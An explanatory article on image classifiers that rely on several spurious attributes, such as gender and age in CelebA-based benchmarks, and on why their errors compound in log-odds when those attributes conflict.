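# Classifiers that rely on several spurious attributes at once, and their errors when those attributes conflict

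## Spurious attributes, groups and the standard test with one bias

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories after training on examples that people have labelled. These examples often contain patterns that have nothing to do with the task. For example, in a large collection of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so a classifier meant to recognise hair colour can raise its score by taking gender into account. Gender is then a *spurious attribute*, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. Many papers call this a *bias attribute*, or simply a *bias*. A classifier that relies on gender does well on most people but badly on those for whom gender suggests the wrong hair colour, here blond men. Real data usually contain several spurious attributes at once, and for some people all of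 them suggest the wrong answer, but researchers developed the basic vocabulary and the usual way of measuring the resulting errors on tests with only one.

### Why training favours any cue that works

Most classifiers learn by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Training computes a loss for each example, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the model to make the average loss small. In symbols, the goal is to find the model f that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. This sum depends only on the labels and the model's outputs, so it does not penalize a model for getting the right label from the wrong part of the picture.

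In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. At least three rules would have worked equally well on the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the experimenters intended.

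In this example, the *target*, which the classifier is meant to predict, is star or moon. The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the target, here shape. Position is the spurious attribute, and the rule "top right or bottom left means star" is a *shortcut*, a learned decision rule that uses a spurious attribute. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025)LPdistinguishes core from spurious features by whether their distribution for a given label stays the same between training and testing, as it does for core features, or changes, as it does for spurious ones. For example, blond hair looks much the same in any set of photographs, but the share of men among blond people can vary a good deal from one set to another.

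A correlation in the data leads to a shortcut only if the spurious attribute is also easy to learn compared with the core feature. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with coloured handwritten digits. In 99% of their training images, the colour was the usual one for the digit. They tested on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, against 96.4% for one whose training data had no such correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, it scored 99.97%, practically the same as without the correlation, although the digit was just as good a clue to the colour as the colour had been to the digit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that a model picks up a spurious feature faster early in training when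 the feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature.

Nam and colleagues also call an example *aligned* with a bias if the shortcut classifies it correctly, and *conflicting* if the shortcut misclassifies it. For instance, a digit in its usual colour is aligned, and one in an unusual colour is conflicting.

### Blond hair and gender in CelebA

Much of this research uses CelebA, a dataset of faces that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, originally for recognising facial attributes in ordinary photographs. According to its official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, all taken from the internet and available for non-commercial research only. A professional labelling company marked every image for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including Blond Hair, Male, Young,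 Smiling and High Cheekbones. The images are split by person, so nobody in the training set appears in the test set.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned CelebA into a test for spurious correlations, with Blond Hair as the target and Male as the only spurious attribute. Each of the four combinations of a class and an attribute value is a *group*. For each group, the table gives the training-set size, from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), and the test accuracy of a model trained with ERM, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

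| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |

Sagawa and colleagues had found nearly the same result, with accuracy of 94.9% on average and 47.8% on the worst group, blond men, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

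The two figures are compatible because blond men are rare. They make up 0.85% of the training set, so a model that misclassified every one of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Raising accuracy on non-blond women by two percentage points would add 0.88 points to the average, which would more than offset that loss. A program that always answered "not blond" would be right 85.1% of the time.

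Gender is far too weak a clue to replace hair colour. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, because three quarters of the women are not blond. Gender is still useful as additional evidence, since 24.2% of the women are blond and only 2.0% of the men, which makes the odds of blond hair about fifteen times higher for a woman. When hair colour is hard to judge, such as dark blond in poor light, a model that adds this evidence will lean towards "not blond" for a man. The accuracies in the table are what one would expect from such a model. Accuracy is about 4 points higher for men than for women among people who are not blond, and about 42 points lower among people who are.

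Having few training examples of a group also causes some of the errors. When Sagawa and colleagues trained until the model fitted its training data almost perfectly, it classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly, including blond men, but only 41.1% of the blond men in the test set. Idrissi and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in an artificial problem where they could see the cause. Their inputs had a core feature that always matched the class, a spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8 and four times the scale, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature for the majority of examples and memorised the rest by their noise. Memorisation didn't help with new examples because their noise was different.

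Worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on the details of training, and average accuracy is almost no help in predicting it. Across four ways of running ERM on this task, Sagawa and colleagues got average accuracies between 94.6% and 95.8%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 47.8%. The setting with the highest average reached only 37.8% on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues later got 79.7% on the worst group with plain ERM. They tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch size, and kept the model that did best on the worst group of a separate validation set. Tuning for the worst group cannot fully explain the improvement, because the two earlier papers did it too. One difference is that Idrissi and colleagues varied the batch size from 2 to 128, while Sagawa and colleagues kept it at 128. ERM can therefore exceed the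 familiar figure of 48%, which comes from a common way of training.

### Three measures of accuracy

Papers on spurious correlations report at least one of three combinations of the four accuracies in the table. Here, acc(g) is the accuracy on group g, and p(g) is that group's share of the training set.

- *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest acc(g). Here it is 47.2%, the figure for blond men.
- *Unbiased accuracy* is the plain mean of the acc(g), with every group counting equally: (89.1 + 47.2 + 95.1 + 99.3) / 4 = 82.7%.
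- *In-distribution accuracy* is the mean weighted by group size, Σ p(g) × acc(g). Here that is 0.141 × 89.1 + 0.009 × 47.2 + 0.440 × 95.1 + 0.411 × 99.3, or 95.6% with unrounded shares.

So the same model scores 47.2%, 82.7% or 95.6%, depending on the measure. The last figure is its accuracy on a population with the same make-up as the training data. In a set of that size and composition, it would make about 7,200 mistakes, roughly 3,500 of them on non-blond women and only 730 on blond men. This figure is useful for estimating the total number of mistakes, but of little use for predicting how the model will perform when the mix of people changes, or for judging whether its accuracy on blond men is acceptable.

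Unbiased accuracy removes the link between target and attribute from the test. It equals the accuracy on a test set with the same number of examples for every combination, which is how Nam and colleagues built theirs. The mean can still be fairly high when accuracy on one group is poor. A model with a mean of 82.7% fails on more than half of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy reveals such failures, but it is noisy because the worst group is usually also the smallest. The 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues reported has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for their average. The larger deviation implies that the worst group has only about 180 test images. With so few images, differences of two or three points between methods mean little. Further biases make the problem worse by splitting the groups into smaller ones, which is one reason why benchmarks with several biases use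 additional measures.

### How groups multiply

Gender is correlated with many other attributes in CelebA. In *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, Seo, Lee and Han (2021) ran the same kind of test on 22 of them, from Heavy Makeup to Double Chin, and ordinary training averaged 39.9% on the worst group. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* that older men and younger women are over-represented, so age is correlated with gender too. A test with gender as its only bias is therefore a simplification.

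Each two-valued bias added to the test doubles the number of groups. With two classes and k such biases, there are 2 × 2^k = 2^(k+1) groups: four for one bias, eight for two and sixteen for three. In a side experiment, Sagawa and colleagues used Wearing Lipstick as a stand-in for gender and added four other attributes, which gave them 64 groups. The 40 attributes of CelebA allow about a trillion combinations. According to *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020), 115,114 of these appear in the images, with an average of fewer than two images each.

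Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, use a coarser division. They group examples only by whether they are aligned or conflicting on each bias, and put both classes together, which halves the number of cells to 2^k. They write G (for "guiding") for aligned and C for conflicting, with one letter per bias in a fixed order, so two biases give the cells GG, GC, CG and CC. In their face benchmark, MultiCelebA, the target is whether a person has high cheekbones, the first bias is gender and the second is age. In the training data, high cheekbones are correlated with being female and with being young, so the cells contain the following people.

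| Cell | Gender | Age | With high cheekbones | With low cheekbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | aligned | aligned | young women | old men |
| GC | aligned | conflicting | old women | young men |
| CG | conflicting | aligned | young men | old women |
| CC | conflicting | conflicting | old men | young women |

The letters describe how a person's spurious attributes relate to the correct answer, so a young woman is in GG if her cheekbones are high and in CC if they are low.

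Kim and colleagues call an example aligned on a bias if it has the attribute value that is most common in its class, whereas Nam and colleagues call it aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly. The two definitions agree when the correlation is strong in both classes. They differ in the blond-hair data, where women are 94.3% of the blond class but also 51.7% of the non-blond class. Non-blond women are therefore aligned by Kim and colleagues' definition, although the shortcut "women are blond" misclassifies all of them.

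The cell that conflicts with every bias (CC for two biases, CCC for three) is the *fully conflicting group*. As biases are added, this group shrinks much faster than the number of cells grows. Suppose that 95% of the examples in each class are aligned with each bias, and that the biases are independent within a class. The fully conflicting group is then 5% of the data with one bias, 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) with two, and 0.0125% with three. In a training set of 100,000 images, that is 5,000 examples, 250, and 12 or 13, respectively.

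## What happens on faces when gender and age both conflict

MultiCelebA's training set is close to the example of two independent 95% biases. Kim and colleagues selected its images so that 95.3% are aligned on gender and 95.3% on age, which leaves 0.22% in the fully conflicting group, made up of old men with high cheekbones and young women with low ones. A classifier they trained on these images with ERM had an accuracy of 97.0% in distribution and 19.0% on the fully conflicting group.

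### How the training set was made

According to their appendix, Kim and colleagues first picked gender and age from CelebA's 40 attributes as the biases, then picked high cheekbones as the target, and finally checked whether a network would use gender and age as shortcuts for it.

They adapted this check from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), a study of which of several equally reliable clues a network relies on most. Scimeca and colleagues train a network only on images in which all the clues agree. For example, each class might have its own colour and its own shape, so that either clue always gives the right answer. They call this a diagonal set because the images lie on the diagonal of a grid of colours against shapes. They then test the network on every combination and count how often its answer matches each clue. With two classes, a network that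 relies entirely on colour matches the colour every time and the shape half the time. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces, networks of three different designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

Kim and colleagues used the GG cell as their diagonal set, which consists of young women with high cheekbones and old men with low ones. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, on these faces and tested it on all combinations of the three attributes. Its answers matched gender and age more often than they matched cheekbones, so it relied more on the two attributes that were irrelevant to the task, even though all three were equally reliable in training. In their main text, Kim and colleagues write that the procedure "revealed that these attributes are strongly correlated with the target class". The procedure only tests which attribute the network relies on most,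 and it cannot reveal a correlation because the attributes in a diagonal set agree perfectly by construction.

The final training set contains 66,952 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, including a few conflicting images. The table gives the composition of each cell and the accuracy of the model trained with ERM. "Old" means anyone not labeled Young in CelebA.

| Cell | With high cheekbones | With low cheekbones | Share of training set | ERM accuracy |
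|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 old men | 90.82% | 98.2% |
| GC (age conflicts) | 2,200 old women | 800 young men | 4.48% | 89.2% |
| CG (gender conflicts) | 2,200 young men | 800 old women | 4.48% | 58.2% |
| CC (both conflict) | 110 old men | 40 young women | 0.22% | 19.0% |

Gender and age predict cheekbone height equally well in this dataset, and within each class they are practically independent. When both point to the same class, they are almost conclusive. Fewer than 1% of the 16,330 old men have high cheekbones, and fewer than 0.1% of the 44,622 young women have low ones.

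### Accuracy in the four cells

The accuracies are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each cell, Kim and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on high cheekbones with its accuracy on low cheekbones, so a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 50%.

A score of 19% is far worse than guessing. If a cell had only 100 test images, half from each class, coin tosses would score this low less than once in a billion attempts. Reversing the model's answers for this cell would raise its accuracy to 81%. The model is responding quite consistently to something in these pictures that points to the wrong answer.

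Together, the two conflicts also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with GG, accuracy is 9 percentage points lower when only age conflicts and 40 points lower when only gender does. Subtracting both losses would leave accuracy in CC at about 49%, roughly the level of guessing, but it is 30 points lower. This fits a simplified model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), in which all the conflicting shortcuts add up against the core feature.

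Gender has a much larger effect than age, although Kim and colleagues made the two equally reliable. One likely reason is that gender is easier to see. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, put pairs of CelebA attributes in competition to find out which ones a network learns more easily. Gender was easier to learn than all the others they compared except glasses and hats, while Young was harder than all but four. The model did not rely on gender alone, because it would then have got everyone in CG wrong, and it got 58.2% right.

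Predicting high cheekbones for every woman and no man would be 95.3% accurate on the same population, without any information about cheekbones. The in-distribution accuracy of 97.0% is only 1.7 percentage points higher.

The model's accuracy may differ between the two halves of CC, which are reported as a single figure. Weighting the four cell accuracies by the cells' sizes gives 95.8%, lower than the reported 97.0%. The cell figures count both classes equally, whereas 73% of the training images show high cheekbones, so the gap suggests that the model recognises high cheekbones better than low ones. It may therefore be even less accurate on the young women in CC, who have low cheekbones, than on the old men.

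Kim and colleagues tuned the settings of every method except ERM for the worst group. The blond-hair results of Idrissi and colleagues showed that such tuning can matter a great deal for ERM, so ordinary training could probably do better than 19.0% here. Even on the training images, the ERM model's loss is higher for the small cells than for the large ones, so it had not fully fitted the exceptions, unlike the blond-hair model that memorised its rare group. The small number of training images therefore does not fully explain the errors.

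### A third bias, without new training

Kim and colleagues also tested a third bias, whether the mouth is slightly open, alongside the first two. They required any added bias to correlate with the target and not duplicate an existing one. Accuracy was 11.1% on the group where all three biases conflict (CCC), compared with 19.0% for CC.

They attribute the decline to the smaller size of the smallest group, which makes the setting harder. But they trained and tuned the models only in the two-bias setting, then evaluated the same models on finer groups. The training images were therefore the same for both figures, and no group in the training data became smaller between the two tests.

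They split the CC cell in two, according to whether the mouth also conflicts. If 11.1% is the accuracy on the part where it does, accuracy on the other part must be somewhere in the twenties, assuming the parts are of broadly similar size. The 19.0% average hid this difference. One part of any group will score at or below the group's average, but here it is the part with conflicting mouths, which suggests that the model also uses the mouth or something that goes with it, such as a smile. Group size can play only a more limited role, in that the model had few CCC examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues put this group at 0.07% of the training set, or about 47 images.

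That number also shows that the third bias is much weaker than the first two. About a third of the CC images conflict on the mouth. If the mouth had been aligned as often as gender and age, and independently of them, CCC would have had only 7 images. The test therefore covers a model with two strong biases and one moderate one, and we can't use it to predict what would happen after training with three strong ones.

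In another test of this kind, they added smiling as a fourth bias, and accuracy on the group that conflicts with all four fell to 6.0%. Smiling is a questionable choice because it physically lifts the cheeks. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.683 between smiling and high cheekbones across all of CelebA. The people who labelled the photographs may well have marked high cheekbones partly because they saw a smile. If so, smiling helps determine the label and is closer to a core feature than a spurious one. The same concern applies, less strongly, to an open mouth.

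### Correlations that CelebA does not have

The strong link between age and high cheekbones comes from how MultiCelebA was selected from CelebA. Park and He find that Young is approximately uncorrelated with High Cheekbones in the full CelebA dataset, whereas the cell counts of MultiCelebA imply a correlation of 0.88. Age would be of little use for this task to a classifier trained on all of CelebA, so the 19.0% does not estimate how such a classifier performs on old men with high cheekbones.

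By controlling the correlations, Kim and colleagues could make gender and age equally reliable and compare all four cells. Their result shows that ordinary training can produce errors this large when two attributes each go with the label 95% of the time. MultiCelebA cannot be used to estimate how often real data contain two biases that strong.

The size of the effect also depends on the target. *BiasEdit* (2026) includes a similar test on a version of CelebA with artificial gender and age biases, but with smiling as the target. Ordinary training reached 96.62% in distribution, almost the same as on MultiCelebA, but its 46.90% on the worst group was much better than MultiCelebA's 19.0%. The comparison is rough because the two tests may differ in the strength of their biases and in how they define the worst group. Still, a smile is easier to recognise than high cheekbones, and a model relies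 less on shortcuts when the core feature is clearer.

### How reliable the labels are

"High cheekbones" is one of the vaguest attributes in CelebA. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 randomly chosen images. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate images in the dataset and counted how often CelebA's labels for the two copies differed.

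| Attribute | Disagreements between two people, of 1,000 images | Contradictions in CelebA, of 5,068 duplicate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 (6.8%) |
| Young | 169 | 190 (3.7%) |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 (3.5%) |
| Male | 23 | 12 (0.2%) |

The two people agreed about high cheekbones no more often than if they had tossed coins. CelebA's labels are much more consistent. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples of each attribute and also judged the High Cheekbones labels reasonably consistent. The labelling company seems to have followed some rule, but because the labels correlate with smiling, the rule may not have been about bone structure.

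There is also good evidence that a network can learn whatever the cheekbone label describes. Kim and colleagues reached 82.6% on CC and 82.4% on GG with a training method that uses gender and age labels. If the cheekbone labels were random, old men labeled "high" would look the same as old men labeled "low", and the same would be true of young women. Any gain on CC would then be a loss on GG, and no method could average more than 50% over the two. Label noise therefore cannot explain most of ERM's errors on CC.

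Wrong cheekbone labels could still affect this cell more than the others. A wrong label changes an example's alignment on both biases at once, so a mislabelled GG image lands directly in CC. This would be a serious problem in a dataset where fully conflicting people are naturally rare. If 1% of 60,802 GG images had the wrong label, 608 of them would end up in a cell with only 150 genuine members. MultiCelebA is less exposed because age and cheekbones are nearly unrelated in CelebA. Old men with high cheekbones and young women with low ones are common there, and the 150 images are a small sample of them.

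The duplicates allow a rough estimate of how many of the 150 cheekbone labels are wrong. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the two labels in a pair contradict each other with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 6.8% gives e ≈ 3.5%, or about 5 wrong labels. The true number is probably higher, since a labeller can make the same mistake on both copies. If the labels were as arbitrary as those of the two people in the experiment, about 75 would be wrong. These 150 are the only training images that contradict both shortcuts, so even a modest number of errors removes a noticeable part of the evidence against the shortcuts.

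Noise in the target labels across the training set also makes gender and age more useful to a model, because cheekbones predict the label less reliably. If the cheekbone labels were completely random and the training images were selected in the same way, only gender and age would help predict the label, and a model that used them fully would score 100% on GG and 0% on CC. The vague target may therefore explain part of the low accuracy on CC, and this would also help explain the milder result for smiling.

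The mouth label has a different problem, which is that CelebA often records it incorrectly, even though people agree about whether a mouth is open. Wu and colleagues estimate that 20.9% of the images marked as not having an open mouth do show one, while only 1.6% of those marked as having one are wrong. (Their abstract reverses the two rates, but their corrected labels, which contain many more open mouths than the originals, match the figures given here.) These errors mix images with aligned and conflicting mouths, so the true difference within the CC cell is probably larger than the three-bias test suggests. Thyagarajan et al. (2023), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, use an automatic method for finding label errors and estimate that more than 30,000 of CelebA's roughly 200,000 images have incorrect tags.

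### Gender and age are not cleanly separate

Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that CelebA applies the label Young differently to men and women. Men marked as young often look much older than women marked as young, and some look older than women marked as not young. Among people with high cheekbones, GG contains young women and CG contains young men. If the young men look older, age changes along with gender between these cells, and some of the 40-point loss that seems to come from gender may come from age. The 9-point loss in GC would then understate the effect of age.

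Gender and age also share visible clues. Park and He report that wearing lipstick correlates at −0.789 with Male and 0.252 with Young, and heavy makeup shows a similar pattern. A classifier that responded to makeup would appear to use gender, and to a lesser extent age, without recognising either. Accuracy by cell cannot distinguish this classifier from one that responds to face shape or wrinkles. The result is the same for a person in the CC cell, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the shortcut.

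CelebA has only two gender categories, and someone else assigned them based on appearance. Park and He point out that its documentation has little information about who did this or how they resolved ambiguous cases. The labels are adequate for detecting this shortcut because they are very consistent and perceived gender is what a classifier can pick up from a photograph. But they do not record how people identify, and they cannot be used to measure errors on people whose appearance fits neither category.

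## Why errors from several biases compound

On MultiCelebA, conflicts on both gender and age reduce the classifier's accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. This can happen because both conflicts push the model's score towards the wrong class, and the predicted class changes only when the score crosses a threshold. The first conflict can move the score most of the way to that threshold with little effect on accuracy, and the second can then move it across.

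### Three ways for two conflicts to combine

Let e be a cell's error rate and acc its accuracy. There are at least three ways to predict e(CC) from the other cells.

- *Excess errors add.* Each conflict adds the same number of percentage points whether or not the other is present, so e(CC) = e(GC) + e(CG) − e(GG). For MultiCelebA this gives 10.8 + 41.8 − 1.8 = 50.8%.
- *Errors occur independently.* Each conflict spoils a fixed share of the answers that would otherwise be right, so acc(CC) = acc(GC) × acc(CG) / acc(GG). This gives an error of 47.1%. It can never exceed the sum, because an answer that both conflicts would spoil counts only once.
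- *Effects add in log-odds.* With L = log(acc / (1 − acc)), the prediction is L(CC) = L(GC) + L(CG) − L(GG). This gives 2.11 + 0.33 − 4.00 = −1.56, which is an accuracy of 17.4% and an error of 82.6%.

Under the log-odds prediction, each conflict multiplies the odds of an error. A conflict on age multiplies them by 6.6 and a conflict on gender by 39, so both together multiply them by about 259. This raises the odds from 0.018 to 4.7, or nearly five errors for every correct answer.

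Errors *compound* when e(CC) is higher than the sum of the excess errors predicts. They compound in MultiCelebA, where the observed error is 81.0%.

If each conflict only made the model misclassify a fixed set of pictures, the error rate under both conflicts could not exceed the sum of the rates under each alone. A higher rate means that the model classifies some pictures correctly under either conflict alone but misclassifies them under both. Alavi's data give a minimum count of such pictures, because the same 5,794 test birds appear in every test condition. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the biases are the background and a watermark. An ERM model misclassified 8.1% of the birds when the background conflicted, 2.7% when the watermark did, and 33.5% when both did. It therefore misclassified at least 22.7% of the birds (33.5 − 8.1 − 2.7), or about 1,300, only when both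 conflicted.

### The additive rule

Alavi derives the log-odds prediction from a simplified model of the data. The model has two equally common classes, and each input has a core feature and several shortcuts. The core feature and each shortcut are two-valued clues, each of which points to the correct class with a fixed probability r, its reliability. The clues are independent within each class, so for a given label, a conflict in one shortcut doesn't change the probability of a conflict in another.

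Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class. The odds start at 1 because the classes are equally common. Every clue that points to class A multiplies the odds of A by r/(1 − r), and every clue that points to class B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of A = Σ log(r/(1 − r)) over clues for A − Σ log(r/(1 − r)) over clues for B

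This way of combining clues is called *naive Bayes*, "naive" because it treats the clues as independent. ERM learns the same sum if the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. This happens because the model's loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and a weighted sum can represent the naive Bayes formula exactly.

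The contribution log(r/(1 − r)) is the clue's *salience*, s. Alavi's Theorem 1 follows directly. For inputs whose core feature points to the correct class, the model classifies a group correctly if and only if

s(core) + Σ s(aligned shortcuts) − Σ s(conflicting shortcuts) > 0.

The left-hand side is the group's *margin*. Alavi proves the same rule for training data in which every clue always matches the label, so the log-odds would be infinite. In that case, long training gives each clue a salience equal to the square of its numerical size, so large clues count for more than faint ones.

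Suppose the core feature is 98% reliable and two shortcuts are each 95% reliable. The core feature's salience is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, and each shortcut's is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

| Conflicting shortcuts | Calculation | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 + 2.94 + 2.94 | +9.78 | correct |
| One | 3.89 + 2.94 − 2.94 | +3.89 | correct |
| Both | 3.89 − 2.94 − 2.94 | −2.00 | wrong |

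Each conflict lowers the margin by 5.89, twice the shortcut's salience, because the model loses evidence for the correct class and gains the same amount against it. But the error rate stays at 0% after the first conflict and rises to 100% after the second, so someone who tested one shortcut at a time would find no errors.

A model that gets the CC cell wrong here is making the best use of its training data. In 100,000 training examples, about 245 have a correct core feature and two conflicting shortcuts, while another 1,805 have a misleading core feature and two correct shortcuts. In both cases the core feature points one way and both shortcuts point the other, so the model can't tell them apart, and following the shortcuts is right 88% of the time. A model that follows the shortcuts in these cases is 99.6% accurate on the whole population, compared with 98% for one that uses only the core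 feature.

The core feature would need to be more than 99.7% reliable to outweigh both shortcuts. A third shortcut of the same strength would raise the requirement to 99.985%, because each shortcut multiplies the odds that the core feature has to overcome by 19.

In one of Alavi's simulations, the core feature was 90% reliable and the model could also use two shortcuts, which were 80% and 75% reliable. Its error rate on ordinary data was 8.5%. Making the stronger shortcut conflict with the correct label in every example raised the error rate by 24.0 percentage points, and doing so with the weaker one raised it by 19.5. If these effects simply added together, the model would be wrong 52% of the time when both shortcuts conflicted with the label, but it was wrong every time.

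The theorem describes a model trained on unlimited data, but in practice moderate amounts are enough for its rule to predict most outcomes. Alavi compared the rule with logistic regressions fitted to random samples, over 7,680 combinations of model and group. The rule gave the wrong outcome for 3.8% of them with 1,000 training examples and for 0.39% with 100,000. All the remaining mismatches were near-ties, with margins below 0.1.

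### The three predictions against published results

In the simplified model, every picture in a cell with an intact core feature has the same margin, so the cell's accuracy is either 0% or 100%. Real photographs differ in how clearly they show the core feature, so margins vary within a cell, and the cell's accuracy is the share of pictures with a margin above zero. If each conflict lowers every margin by a fixed amount, and the margins follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), the effects of the conflicts on the log-odds of accuracy add exactly. With any other distribution they add only approximately.

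The table applies the three formulas to five ERM models. The predictions are calculated from the papers' published accuracies and do not appear in the papers themselves. The MultiCelebA accuracies come from Kim and colleagues. The UrbanCars task, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, is to classify a car as an urban or a country type, with the background and a nearby object as biases. Li and colleagues report an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and how far each conflicting cell falls below it. The accuracy of the fully aligned cell, about 99.2%, is calculated from those figures and the cells' shares of the training set. The last three rows use Alavi's bird data and cover a ResNet-50, which is a standard image-recognition network, and two models that use CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on captioned images.

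| Test | No conflict | One conflict | The other conflict | Both: excess errors add | Both: independent | Both: log-odds add | Both: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCelebA | 1.8% | 10.8% (age) | 41.8% (gender) | 50.8% | 47.1% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| UrbanCars | 0.8% | 17.7% | 13.6% (object) | 30.5% | 28.3% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 8.1% | 2.7% (watermark) | 10.4% | 10.2% | 37.8% | 33.5% |
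| Birds, CLIP, all layers trained | 0.2% | 3.8% | 1.6% (watermark) | 5.2% | 5.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| Birds, CLIP, last layer trained | 0.2% | 5.5% | 3.8% (watermark) | 9.1% | 8.9% | 53.4% | 32.0% |

(All figures are error rates.)

The errors compound in all five cases. In the bird data, the observed error with both conflicts is more than three times the sum of the excess errors, yet the models still classify most of these birds correctly. Errors can therefore compound even when the models do better than guessing.

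The log-odds prediction is the closest of the three in every row, but it is always too high, by 21 percentage points in the last row. The assumed distribution of margins is a likely reason. If the margins follow a normal distribution instead, the same additive rule predicts errors of 74%, 65%, 25%, 15% and 31%, in the order of the table. Every observed error lies between the two predictions. The results are thus compatible with conflicts whose effects simply add up in the margin, but this is weak confirmation because the two predictions are far apart.

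The near-perfect match for MultiCelebA is partly luck. The accuracy of its GG cell is 98.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across training runs. Raising that figure by 0.7 points increases the predicted error from 82.6% to 89%, and lowering it by 0.7 points reduces the predicted error to 77%. The prediction is this sensitive because, close to 100%, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in log-odds. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and the formula can't be used. This happens with Multi-Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colours on the left and right are the biases. Kim and colleagues report ERM errors there of 0.0%, 3.5%, 20.5% and 79.2%. The errors clearly compound, since the last is much larger than the sum of the middle two (24.0%), but the 0.0% error makes it impossible to tell how closely they follow the log-odds rule.

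The same ceiling hides differences in how strongly cues affect language models. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models to recommend one of two equivalent products after adding a promotional sentence, such as a best-seller claim, to one of them. In each of six versions of the test, the models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time, so the cues looked about equally effective. To measure each cue's strength, the researchers raised the promoted product's price until the models chose it only half the time, which took increases of 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy under a single conflict can hide differences in its remaining margin.

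Applying the rule to average saliences measured on a real network can also mislead. In the bird data, Alavi measured average saliences of about 4.7 for the bird and 3.5 for the background and watermark combined. The rule would predict no errors from these averages, even when the background and watermark both conflict with the bird, but the model misclassified a third of the birds. The errors came from pictures in which the bird was less clear than average or the shortcuts had a larger effect.

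### A direct test with four shortcuts

To test additivity without this problem, Alavi measured the effect of each conflict on each picture individually. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs, using 4,000 training images per class, and added four artificial shortcuts: a black or white patch in a corner, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and a faint pattern of horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others within each class.

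Because the shortcuts are artificial, Alavi could draw every test image with all sixteen combinations of them. The test had three steps:

1. Record the network's margin for an image when all four shortcuts are aligned.
2. Flip one shortcut at a time and record how much the margin drops.
3. For a combination of two or more flips, subtract the individual drops from the original margin, and predict an error if the result is below zero.

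A group's predicted accuracy is the share of its images with a positive predicted margin. Across 880 combinations of network and group, these predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in observed accuracy. They were off by 1.0 percentage point on average and 16.0 points at worst.

The high R² somewhat overstates how good the predictions are. Group accuracies in this experiment range from 0% to 100%, so even moderately good predictions would explain most of the variation. Most of the 80 networks were also trained on edited images in which at least one shortcut was random and therefore useless. Flipping a shortcut that a network ignores has hardly any effect, which makes the combined effect easy to predict. Still, the average error of one point is small, and is good evidence that a deep network's margins can be nearly additive.

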